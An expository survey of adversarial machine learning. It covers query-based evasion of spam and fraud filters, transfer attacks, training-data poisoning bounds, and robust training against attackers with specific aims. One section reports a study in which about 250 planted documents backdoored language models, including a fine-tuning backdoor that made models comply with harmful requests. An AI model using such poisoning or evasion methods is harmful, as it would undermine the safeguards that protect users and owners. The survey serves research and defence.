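Lowd and Meek give the attacker one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a manipulation cost for every change to his ideal message. He can submit any message and learn its label. He wants the lowest-cost message that gets through and doesn't care about the rest of the boundary. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if he can always find that message with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. If he can always get within a factor $k$ of the lowest cost, the family is ACRE $k$-learnable.

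Suppose a linear classifier has continuous features, and the attacker changes his blocked message into one that passed, one feature at a time. The label must change at some step, so after at most $n$ queries, where $n$ is the number of features, he knows one feature that affects the label. He then tries the value halfway between that feature's last blocked value and its first passed value, and keeps halving the gap. After ten of these queries he knows where the label changes to within a thousandth of the original gap, and after twenty, to within a millionth.

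Starting from a message next to the boundary, the attacker can measure the weight of each other feature by finding how far that feature has to move to change the label. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight. With 100 features and about 20 steps of binary search for each, he needs roughly 2,000 answers from the classifier to learn all the weights up to a common scale.

The lowest-cost disguise then changes only one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. For example, suppose feature A has a weight of 2 and costs 3 per unit, while feature B has a weight of 1 and costs 1 per unit. Lowering the score by 6 costs the attacker 9 if he changes only A, 6 if he changes only B, and more than 6 if he changes both. Because he knows the weights only approximately, he may pick a feature slightly worse than the best. Lowd and Meek prove that he can still get within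 a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost for any $\varepsilon>0$ (here a tolerance, not a perturbation budget).

Halving doesn't work for yes-or-no features such as the presence of a word. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to know this to do well. If he just wants to make as few changes as possible, he can start from the message that passes and repeatedly undo any change he doesn't need, or replace two changes with a single new one. When neither step is possible, his message has at most twice as many changes as the best one. If a message with fewer than half as many changes also passed, its most useful change would be worth more than his two least useful ones together, so he could still make a replacement.

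Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (another name for logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could change only words from a fixed list, either 23,000 English words or the 1,000 most common ones.

| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median cost, relative to the lowest | Median queries | Most queries |
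|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive Bayes, 23,000 words** | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| **Naive Bayes, 1,000 words** | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| **Maximum entropy, 23,000 words** | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| **Maximum entropy, 1,000 words** | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

No disguise changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. The shorter list cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten but required changing a few more words. The maximum entropy filter was easier to beat because more of its words have large weights.

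The figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first word that mattered (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could avoid most of these failures by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of messages. The model doesn't limit the number of queries, though a mail provider might well notice an account that receives 10,000 variants of one message. The attack also requires the filter to stay the same throughout, and Lowd and Meek leave open how useful the filter's answers would be if its owner often retrained it.

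### Evading a curved boundary

Many detectors aren't linear. One common type flags everything outside a sphere around normal activity. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to every classifier for which either the blocked or the passed inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. For linear classifiers, both sets are convex.

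Reconstructing a convex boundary in general takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but Nelson and colleagues show that evasion can take far fewer. Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker wants to minimize the total change to his ideal message, added up over the $D$ features. The messages within a total change of $C$ form a diamond around the ideal message. The diamond has $2D$ corners, and at each corner the whole change is in one feature. If the filter blocks all the corners, it blocks the whole diamond, because every point in it is a weighted average of corners. If the filter passes a corner, the attacker has a disguise with a total change of $C$. So $2D$ queries are enough to determine whether a change of $C$ suffices, and he can search for the smallest sufficient change by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

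Suppose there are 100 features and the attacker knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000. Ten halvings bring him within 1% of it, so he needs at most $200\times10=2{,}000$ queries. With $D$ features and $L$ halvings, this method takes on the order of $LD$ queries, and an improved version takes on the order of $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than the larger of $D$ and $L$, which is 100 here. The improved version is therefore close to the best possible, and on linear classifiers it needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

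The result depends on how the size of a change is measured. If it is measured by Euclidean length, the messages within a given distance form a ball, which has no corners, and the attacker may have to probe exponentially many directions before he can rule out a smaller change that gets through. This applies only when the blocked set is convex. If the passed set is convex, as with the sphere around normal activity, a randomized search needs only polynomially many queries for any convex measure of size.

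Neural networks generally have neither property, so these guarantees don't cover them. The proofs also assume that the classifier always gives the same input the same label, which excludes randomized classifiers, where repeated attempts can work differently.

### Attacks that carry over to another classifier

An attacker who can't submit queries has to rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in 2013, between networks with different designs and between networks trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it happens because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one also fools the other.

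The model from Schmidt and colleagues, with its 10,000 noisy features, lets us calculate how much of an attack carries over. Suppose the owner and the attacker each train a classifier on examples the other doesn't see. The table shows how much the owner's average margin, which is 10,000 without an attack, falls when the attacker moves every feature by 0.5.

| Examples on each side | Attacker knows the owner's weights | Attacker uses his own weights |
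|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 800 |
| 9 | 7,800 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,800 |

When each classifier is trained on one example, their weights are mostly unrelated noise, and only 4% of the attack's effect carries over. With 100 examples each, the classifiers learn nearly the same pattern, and 95% carries over. Secrecy in this model therefore protects a badly trained classifier much better than a well-trained one. At 100 examples, an attack with a budget of 0.5 leaves the margin positive, but a budget of 1.1 would be enough to get the average input misclassified, whether or not the attacker knew the weights.

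Transferred attacks can also expose weaknesses that a direct attack misses. The network defended by a block based on differential equations still labeled about 7% of images correctly under a search with full access to it, but it mislabeled those too when testers tried changes made for the original, undefended network. Full knowledge can't make an ideal attacker weaker, but real searches follow gradients, and an undefended network's gradients can be more useful.

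### Refusing to answer near the boundary

An owner worried about queries can let the classifier refuse some of them, for instance by sending a payment to a human reviewer. In the September 2026 preprint *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad asks which queries a classifier should refuse. In the paper's example, a fraud filter gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1, accepts it if the score is below a threshold, and may refuse 30% of ordinary traffic.

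One option is to refuse 30% of payments at random, whatever their scores. An attacker who knows the threshold can then submit a payment that scores just below it, which is accepted 70% of the time, and try again if it is refused. The other option is to refuse the 30% of payments closest to the threshold. If scores are spread evenly, the filter refuses every payment within 0.15 of the threshold, and the attacker can't get a payment accepted from inside that band however often he tries.

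Against an attacker who doesn't know the threshold, refusing close cases has a drawback, because every refusal reveals that the threshold is near. Gaikwad compares the number of queries this attacker needs to copy the classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, when the classifier comes from a class of VC dimension $d$. Leaving out smaller factors, the number is of order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ with random refusals},\qquad d\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{ with refusals near the boundary}.$$

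With $d=10$ and base-2 logarithms, that is about 1,000 queries compared with 66 for an error of 1%, and 10,000 compared with 100 for an error of 0.1%.

The larger rate is for the worst-case distribution of ordinary inputs. For linear classifiers and bell-shaped data, Gaikwad finds that the two rates differ only by constant factors. The fast rate also requires a refusal band no wider than about $\varepsilon$, because a refusal from a wide band reveals little about where the boundary is. A band wide enough to stop an attacker who knows the threshold may therefore reveal much less than the formula suggests.

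A more serious problem is that the proof of the slow rate treats the attacker's queries as if he drew them from ordinary traffic, although the model lets him choose them. The proof of the fast rate has him search by repeated halving, where the ordinary labels narrow the search and a refusal only ends it early. An attacker facing random refusals could run the same search and resubmit whenever he got a refusal. With a 30% refusal rate he would need about 1.4 times as many queries, or roughly 95 instead of 66. The gap between 1,000 and 66 therefore seems to come from letting the attacker choose his queries under one rule but not the other. A refusal near the boundary still leaks information, but the preprint doesn't establish that the leak helps the attacker that much.

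In Gaikwad's experiments, the classifier reveals much more. With each label, it returns the nearest input that would get the other label, as some systems do to explain a decision. For a linear classifier, one such answer determines the whole boundary, because the line between the two inputs meets the boundary at a right angle. On seven tasks, an attacker who trained a copy on these answers needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries to reach 98% agreement with the original than one who got only the labels of randomly chosen inputs.

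According to the abstract, the factor of 200 comes from a comparison with a published attack that chooses its queries well, but Gaikwad ran that attack on only one task, predicting people's income. On that task, after 200 queries, the copy made using the extra information disagreed with the original on 1.8% of inputs, compared with 5.3% for the copy made using well-chosen queries and 9.5% for the one made using random queries. An owner who explains individual decisions in this way should probably assume that an attacker will soon know the classifier.

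### Corrupting the training data

A poisoning attacker's power depends mainly on how much of the training data he can change. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave him every other advantage. Their attacker knows the true labels, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm, and he has unlimited computing power. But each training example is under his control only with probability $\beta$. They proved that, for practically any class of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once

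$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

An error below 10% is possible only if the attacker controls less than 1/11 of the examples, or about 9.1%. For an error below 1%, the limit is about 0.99%.

The proof uses two worlds that produce the same training data but need different rules. Suppose a filter's owner collects examples of spam and of legitimate mail separately, and wants an error below 10% on each. Advertisements are always spam and personal notes are always legitimate. In World 1, invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate. In World 2, these two labels are swapped. The table shows the mix of messages in the spam examples when the attacker controls 1/11 of them.

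| | Advertisements | Invoices | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1, real spam** | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| **World 2, real spam** | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| **Either world, after the attack** | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In World 1 the attacker plants newsletters among the spam and invoices among the legitimate examples. In World 2 he swaps the two. Personal notes take the place of advertisements in the legitimate examples. The owner sees the same mixture in both worlds, so more examples don't help. A rule that is right about invoices and newsletters in one world is wrong about both in the other, where it misclassifies 10% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. An owner who guesses between the two rules will choose the wrong one at least half the time in one of the worlds.

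The limit is the value of $\beta$ that solves $\beta=(1-\beta)\varepsilon$, at which the planted messages are exactly as common as the real ones they imitate. An attacker who controls more than this can get the same balance by leaving some of his examples unaltered. He also needs less knowledge than Kearns and Li allow him. In each world he plants the same kind of message every time, so he has to know the true labels and how common each kind of message is, but he doesn't need to know anything about the learning algorithm.

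Random errors do much less damage. If a faulty process flips 40% of labels at random, 60% of the copies of any message still have the right label, and with enough data the owner can see which label is more common. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) reports that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to learn to any accuracy when random flips affect a fixed share of labels below one half. With an adversary, it reports, the error essentially cannot fall below the share of the data that is corrupted.

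Kearns and Li also show that an owner can get close to the limit. If some rule in the class is perfect and the attacker controls less than $\varepsilon/4$ of the examples, a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples will have an error below $\varepsilon$, given enough data. For an error below 10%, the attacker must control less than 2.5% of the examples. But finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

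Getting close to the limit also takes more data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* proves that if the attacker's share is $\Delta$ below the limit, the owner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2}+\frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, up to logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$, the formula gives 2,000 examples when the attacker controls one percentage point less than the limit, and 110,000 when he controls a tenth of a point less.

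Ordinary learning algorithms can fail long before the limit. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested the attack that raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary on SpamBayes, an open-source filter. With 10,000 genuine training messages, 101 planted ones made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. The attacker controlled 1% of the data, which under Kearns and Li's limit rules out only error rates below about 1%. The filter did far worse because it learns a separate score for each word, and one planted message can shift the scores of tens of thousands of words. Nelson proposed leaving out any training message that makes the filter measurably worse.

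Regular retraining gives an attacker another way to mislead a classifier. Nelson also studied a monitor that learns what normal network traffic looks like and updates itself every week. Within a few weeks, an attacker who increased his planted traffic by 5% or 15% a week greatly raised the share of attacks the monitor missed. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

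### A few hundred documents

Large language models learn from text collected from the public web, where almost anyone, including an attacker, can publish. Researchers used to measure this threat by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. By that measure, larger models seem safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behavior here was to produce gibberish.

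The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and about 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. Souly and colleagues also planted examples in the smaller datasets used to fine-tune finished models, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Success again depended mostly on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

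This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, whose bound concerns the average error on ordinary inputs. The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the model can behave badly whenever the trigger appears without visibly affecting the average. An owner who measures only average performance will miss the backdoor. The attacker needs some access both during training, to plant the backdoor, and afterward, to get the trigger into an input.

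In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate varied with how the planted examples had been mixed into the data, but Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Their largest model is also small by current standards, so it is still unclear whether a few hundred documents would be enough to backdoor the biggest models in use.

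## Are real attackers fully opposed, and what does it cost to assume so?

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants only one particular failure. Fraudsters and malware writers seem to be similar. A fraudster wants a payment approved and, like the spammer in the 2004 game, gains nothing when the classifier blocks someone honest.

*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) turns this picture of the spammer into a model. It treats every malicious message in the training data as a spammer's "ideal" message, the one he would keep sending if no filter blocked it. He looks for the variation closest to his ideal that gets through. He can make only a few attempts, because each one means sending a real batch of email, and he limits how far he will depart from his ideal. If nothing within those limits passes, he sends the ideal message anyway.

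### What the evidence covers

This model is plausible, which is a low standard, but much research on adversarial examples doesn't meet it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ask researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons to describe at least one real situation that fits those rules, with an existing system and an attacker who has a motive. They accept hypothetical future threats, but consider an honest attempt at such a description, even a rough one, the bare minimum.

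The standard image test lets an attacker change each color value by at most 8/255, but it is hard to name a real attacker bound by that rule. Someone posting a banned picture needs viewers to recognize it but doesn't need the alteration to be invisible. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard rules apply to vision systems in use, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

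In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry summed up their view of practice as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese on this point for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. The paper considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attacks.

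Failing to find such attackers is only weak evidence that there are none, since a successful evasion may leave nothing to find. More importantly, the finding concerns attackers' methods, from which we can infer little about their aims. An attacker may use trial and error or compute gradients, whether they want to cause every possible error or get one payment approved. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) grants that real attackers may just try many variants, but assumes that they would run much the same search as a gradient-based attack, choosing the candidate changes at random. Under that assumption, attackers without gradients are less efficient but just as opposed to the classifier.

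Later mail is better evidence of spammers' aims, because a model that assumes the wrong aims should predict it badly. Brückner and Scheffer's tests on later mail suggest that assuming full opposition is wrong for spam, but still more useful than ignoring the attacker.

Some malicious senders may hardly adapt. Benfield and colleagues trained an ordinary filter on old data and tested it year by year. Its performance tended to decline on email but not on fake product reviews. The researchers suggest that the fake reviewers changed their tactics less, although email also changes for reasons unrelated to filters.

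### Saboteurs

Someone who wants the classifier itself to fail comes much closer to full opposition. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) distinguishes this motive from those of attackers who want to take something and attackers who, like spammers, want to slip past a defense for some other purpose. A "suppressive" adversary has the payoff

$$u_D = U_{\text{ideal}} - U_{\text{actual}},$$

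the gap between what other people could have achieved and what they do achieve. If the ideal is fixed, every loss to them is an equal gain to him, so his conflict with them is zero-sum.

This kind of saboteur is as happy to see an invoice blocked as an advertisement delivered. The poisoning attack that raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary would suit him, because it makes people give up on the filter. But Hirota presents the suppressive adversary as an ideal type and gives no field evidence of how common such people are.

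Even a saboteur may not act like the attacker in the minimax problem, who causes every error he can as soon as he can. Hirota lets the adversary choose when to strike. Suppose he could cause a loss of 10 today or 15 next year, when more people depend on the system, and he values a loss next year at 80% of the same loss today. Waiting is worth 12 to him and striking now is worth 10, so he waits. If the weakness would otherwise disappear, he would give up as much as 2 to keep it open. Meanwhile, the owner sees a classifier that works and a record of past attacks that includes none of his.

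### Changes that leave the message working

In most of the theory, the attacker directly changes a list of numbers. A real attacker changes a message, a program or a network connection, from which software computes the numbers. Suppose an intrusion detector records the bytes sent, the number of packets and the average packet size. An attacker can't change the average without changing at least one of the other two. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives such links between features as another reason gradient-based attacks are impractical against these detectors.

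The abstract model permits some impossible changes, but it also makes some easy ones look expensive. A common manipulation cost adds up the changes to all the features:

$$c(x',x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x'_i-x_i|,$$

where $a_i$ is how much feature $i$ matters to the attacker. If every word has $a_i=1$, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears. Replacing "money" with "Thursday" costs 2 as well, although only that change spoils the advertisement. Li and Vorobeychik therefore group words that can stand in for one another, including misspellings, and make swaps within a group free. On emails from the energy company Enron, this made evasion significantly cheaper, and the larger the groups were, the cheaper it became.

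How many words a filter should check depends partly on whether spammers can freely swap them for synonyms. Filter owners often keep only the most informative words, since the others mainly add noise. But a spammer can then replace one of those words with a synonym that the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik tested four kinds of classifier with word lists of different lengths, and the best list was usually longer under attack.

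The many features of the classifier that added up 10,000 weak features made it fragile, because the attacker could freely change all of them slightly. But a spammer has to change words one at a time, so a filter that looks at more words leaves him fewer ways around it. An owner who assumes the wrong set of permitted changes may therefore choose the wrong kind of classifier, not just one that is too cautious.

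A simple remedy is to treat each group as a single feature, such as "money or cash". This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's filters on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Li and Vorobeychik also computed a filter by solving a Stackelberg game against about 100 representative spammers, each with his own ideal message. It had clearly lower error than the alternatives in every test. But the simulated attackers in those tests followed the same model the method assumes, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much it would help against real spam.

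*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) gives a method that works with any classifier and almost any model of the attacker. The owner trains a classifier, computes each attacker's best disguise against it, adds the disguises to the training data and retrains, repeating until every new disguise is already in the data. The training loss then includes the attackers' current disguises as well as their earlier ones, so the loss under attack can't be higher than the training loss. In the paper's experiments this took 5 to 20 rounds.

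The same paper calls zero-sum models of evasion overly conservative, especially when a surrogate loss replaces the error count. The hinge loss, for example, gives a spam message with score $s$ a loss of $\max(0,1-s)$. A disguised message with a score of −1 has a loss of 2, and one with a score of −9 has a loss of 10, though each delivers one advertisement. An attacker who maximizes this loss keeps altering his message long after it would get through, so the owner trains mainly against those extremes. A spammer who loses something with every change stops once his message would get through.

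The gain from restricting the attacker is less clear on real data. Benfield and colleagues required each altered message to stay similar to a real one and ran their method from 100 random starting points. The restricted version gave much more consistent results than the unrestricted one, so the owner needs fewer attempts to find a good filter. The best scores improved less, and they came from choosing the best settings for each test year in hindsight.

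The limit that worked well was also surprisingly strict. Benfield and colleagues used a required similarity of 0.999 for their main comparison, and a limit of 0.9 gave the lowest median performance throughout. In their demonstration, the realistic rewording of a fake security warning had a similarity of only 0.992, although the demonstration represented each email with fewer numbers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The strict limit also kept the results closest to those of an ordinary filter, differing by 0.014, compared with 0.020 for the loosest limit. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the simulated attacker, whether or not this also made the attacker more realistic.

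### The loss of clean accuracy

An owner who assumes full opposition loses accuracy and gains nothing if nobody attacks. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured this loss with ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. The network labeled 93.1% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training, but only 79.8% after adversarial training. Adversarial training raised its accuracy against a fully opposed attacker with a budget of 8/255 from 0% to 45.5%.

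By these figures, if all errors harm the owner equally, adversarial training raises average accuracy only when the attacker alters more than about 23% of the images. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as any other, the training is worthwhile once the attacker alters more than about 3%.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that such a loss can be unavoidable. They used data like the earlier example of one strong feature and 100 weak ones. Suppose the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, matches the true label 95% of the time, while the weak features together identify the label almost perfectly. The attacker can shift the weak features of a positive input until they look exactly like those of a negative one, but he can't disguise the strong feature.

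The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of inputs, so it must overrule the strong feature in at least four out of five of the cases where that feature is wrong. But the attacker can make an ordinary positive input look just like a negative one whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier will then call it negative at least four times out of five, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. No classifier for these data can therefore have both 99% clean accuracy and good accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

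In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues disputed that real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They found that in common image collections, pictures from different classes differ by more than twice the change an attacker is usually allowed to make, so some rule is both accurate and robust. The minimum errors that Bhagoji and colleagues calculated for CIFAR-10 support this finding, but both results are limited because a rule that fits one collection of pictures may fail on new ones.

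Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from limited data and imperfect training. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network listed there. The comparison is not quite fair, because the robust network was trained on extra synthetic images that might have improved an ordinary network too. Still, an owner with a small network and no extra data should expect to lose closer to the 13 points that Ehrenberg and colleagues measured.

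### Training against particular aims

Ehrenberg and colleagues try to reduce the loss by building the attacker's goals into the training method. They describe these goals with a utility matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier might give. The entry $u(y,y')$ is what the attacker gains when an input of class $y$ gets the label $y'$. This is the matrix for a seller who wants an item to look more expensive than it is.

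| True class | Labeled cheap | Labeled mid-priced | Labeled expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mid-priced** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expensive** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fully opposed attacker has a 1 everywhere except on the diagonal. The seller has only three of those six 1s, so a classifier defending against him can ignore the other three errors.

An owner who doesn't know the matrix can list the plausible ones, which form the "incentive uncertainty set" $U$, and train against the worst of them:

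$$\min_\theta\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\eta_u),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \eta_u\in\arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon} u\big(y,f_\theta(x+\eta)\big).$$

This is adversarial training if $U$ contains every matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and ordinary training if $U$ contains only the matrix of zeros. Shrinking $U$ never raises the lowest error the owner could achieve against it, but gives no guarantee against an attacker whose matrix is outside $U$.

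With ten classes, there are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible attackers who each want exactly one wrong label per class. Training against all of them is still feasible, because an attack on a dog image doesn't affect an attack on a truck image, so the method can find the worst target for each true class separately. Sometimes a single matrix can represent the whole set of attackers. In CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, an attacker might only want animals mistaken for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. A matrix with a 1 for every such pair includes all the pairs he could want, so a defense against that matrix covers him.

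Ehrenberg and colleagues first tested the adversarially trained ResNet18 on attackers with fewer aims than those it was trained against. Against attackers with one target per class, its accuracy averaged 69.9%, and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the targets. With three targets per class, the average was 58.5%. Both averages are well above the network's 45.5% accuracy against fully opposed attackers.

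Training on the attacker's actual targets does better still. Ehrenberg and colleagues sorted the one-target attackers into ten groups by difficulty. The average improvement was at least 6 points in every group and as much as 10 for weaker attackers. With many targets per class, the average improvement was about 3 points. The table gives accuracies for a random sample of one-target attackers, whose average differs slightly from the one above.

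| ResNet18 trained with | No attack | One-target attacker | Full opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full opposition | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| The attacker's actual targets | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |

A defender who knows the attacker's targets recovers most of the lost clean accuracy and gains 8 points of accuracy under the expected attack. Against a fully opposed attacker, accuracy falls by 15 points but doesn't collapse, so defending some targets evidently partly protects others.

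The improvement depends on which errors the attacker wants. Networks confuse a dog with a cat far more easily than with a truck, so adversarial training deals mostly with confusions within a group, such as animals. That training is wasted if the attacker only wants dogs labeled as trucks. Networks trained against one-target attackers were less accurate when the attackers had more within-group targets (a correlation of −0.84).

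Few owners would know an exact target for every class. They might know only whether an attacker wants errors within a group or across groups, perhaps because an error within a group is less likely to attract attention. The next table shows how much this limited knowledge helps. The middle column gives accuracy against an attacker who wants every error of the stated kind.

| Attacker's aim and training method | No attack | Expected attacker | Full opposition |
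|---|---|---|---|
| **Within groups**, trained on that aim | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| **Within groups**, adversarial training | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| **Across groups**, trained on that aim | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| **Across groups**, adversarial training | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

When the attacker wants errors across groups, knowing that goal raises accuracy by 6 points under attack and 5 points without one. When the attacker wants errors within groups, it raises accuracy by 3 points under attack and slightly lowers it without one. The 3-point gain may not be reliable, because another adversarially trained ResNet18 in the same paper scores 81.7% without an attack and 48.0% under full opposition, about 2 points better on both measures than the one in the table.

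On CIFAR-100, a network trained on the right targets is 76.4% accurate against one-target attackers, compared with 50.5% for an adversarially trained network. The first network labels only 53.9% of unaltered images correctly, so attacking it makes it *more* accurate. As with training on a single-step attack, the network has probably learned to read the true class from the attacker's change, since the simulated attacker pushes each class toward its own fixed target. Its advantage would vanish if the attacker left the images alone, because the adversarially trained network labels 55.5% of unaltered images correctly. The CIFAR-10 results show no such reversal.

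### Preparing for the wrong attacker

An owner who trains against particular attacker goals may have guessed those goals wrong. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this case on VGG, another image network, with attackers who knew which errors the owner had not prepared for and tried to cause them.

| VGG trained with | No attack | Attack within groups | Attack across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 89.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
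| Attacks within groups | 72.2% | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Attacks across groups | 80.3% | 23.8% | 69.8% |
| Full opposition | 67.7% | 46.4% | 56.8% |

If the owner expects attacks across groups and trains for them, accuracy under attack is 13.0 points higher than if the owner had assumed full opposition when the guess is right, and 22.6 points lower when it is wrong. On attacked images alone, guessing raises expected accuracy only if the owner is at least 63% sure. For an owner who expects attacks within groups, the gain is 4.5 points and the loss is 8.3, but the required confidence is almost the same, at 65%.

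The answer changes if most images are unaltered. If the attacker alters one image in ten and the owner has wrongly prepared for attacks across groups, average accuracy is about 75%, compared with 66% for the network prepared for full opposition, because preparing for attacks across groups lowered clean accuracy less. But an ordinary network with no defense would average 80%. A defense is therefore justified here only if errors under attack are more harmful than other errors.

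The true robust accuracies under full opposition may be lower than those in the table. Against the network trained on attacks across groups, the attacker who wanted errors within groups reduced accuracy to 23.8%, while the attacker who accepted any error reduced it only to 25%. An ideal attacker can't do worse when more errors count as success, so the search for any error must have missed some.

An owner can hedge by training against attackers with other aims as well as the expected ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, this kept some advantage over adversarial training when the attacker had the expected aims, even when 80% of the training attacks came from other attackers. But adversarial training was better against the worst attacker the owner hadn't expected, however much the owner hedged.

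Another hedge is to train against a simulated attacker who tries the expected targets in order of preference and settles for any error if they all fail. In a test with two ranked targets per class, this method was almost 5 points worse than adversarial training under full opposition and at most 1.3 points better against the expected attacker. Hedging this way can therefore lose nearly all the benefit of knowing the attacker's aims.

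### The case for assuming the worst

Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to work out what attackers want from past attacks. Their work bears on one argument for the worst-case assumption, that nobody knows what attackers want. When one-target attackers had attacked an ordinary network, every target could be identified from the wrong labels. Attacks on an adversarially trained network often failed, and only 54% of its wrong labels matched the attacker's target, but taking the most frequent wrong label for each class still recovered 90% of the matrix. An owner who also knew the exact change to each image could recover all of it.

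That would answer the objection if real attackers, like the simulated ones, never changed their aims. The owner would also need the unaltered originals to know what the attacker changed, and Benfield and colleagues note that these are rarely available. New attackers, and saboteurs who are waiting to act, leave no record to learn from.

The history of image spam shows attackers changing methods quickly, but it doesn't show them changing aims, so it doesn't establish that they will switch to whatever the owner leaves undefended. A spammer has no reason to start blocking honest mail just because the filter has become easy to fool in that direction. Switching is a greater danger where the same person can profit from several errors. A seller who can't get a cheap item labeled expensive may settle for mid-priced, so an owner who defends only against the seller's favorite label has made the set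 $U$ too small. The owner can avoid that mistake by including every label the seller would gain from, without assuming that the seller also wants his goods to look cheap.

The mathematical argument for assuming the worst case is that a guarantee against a fully opposed attacker also holds against any less hostile one. Ehrenberg and colleagues accept this and call adversarial training "safer" than their own method, but only for a fixed perturbation budget. The budget is also a guess about the attacker, and evidence from spam suggests that it is often a worse guess than one about his aims. We can be fairly sure that a spammer wants people to read his advertisement, but much less sure how much he will alter the message, by any measure of distance, to get it past the filter.
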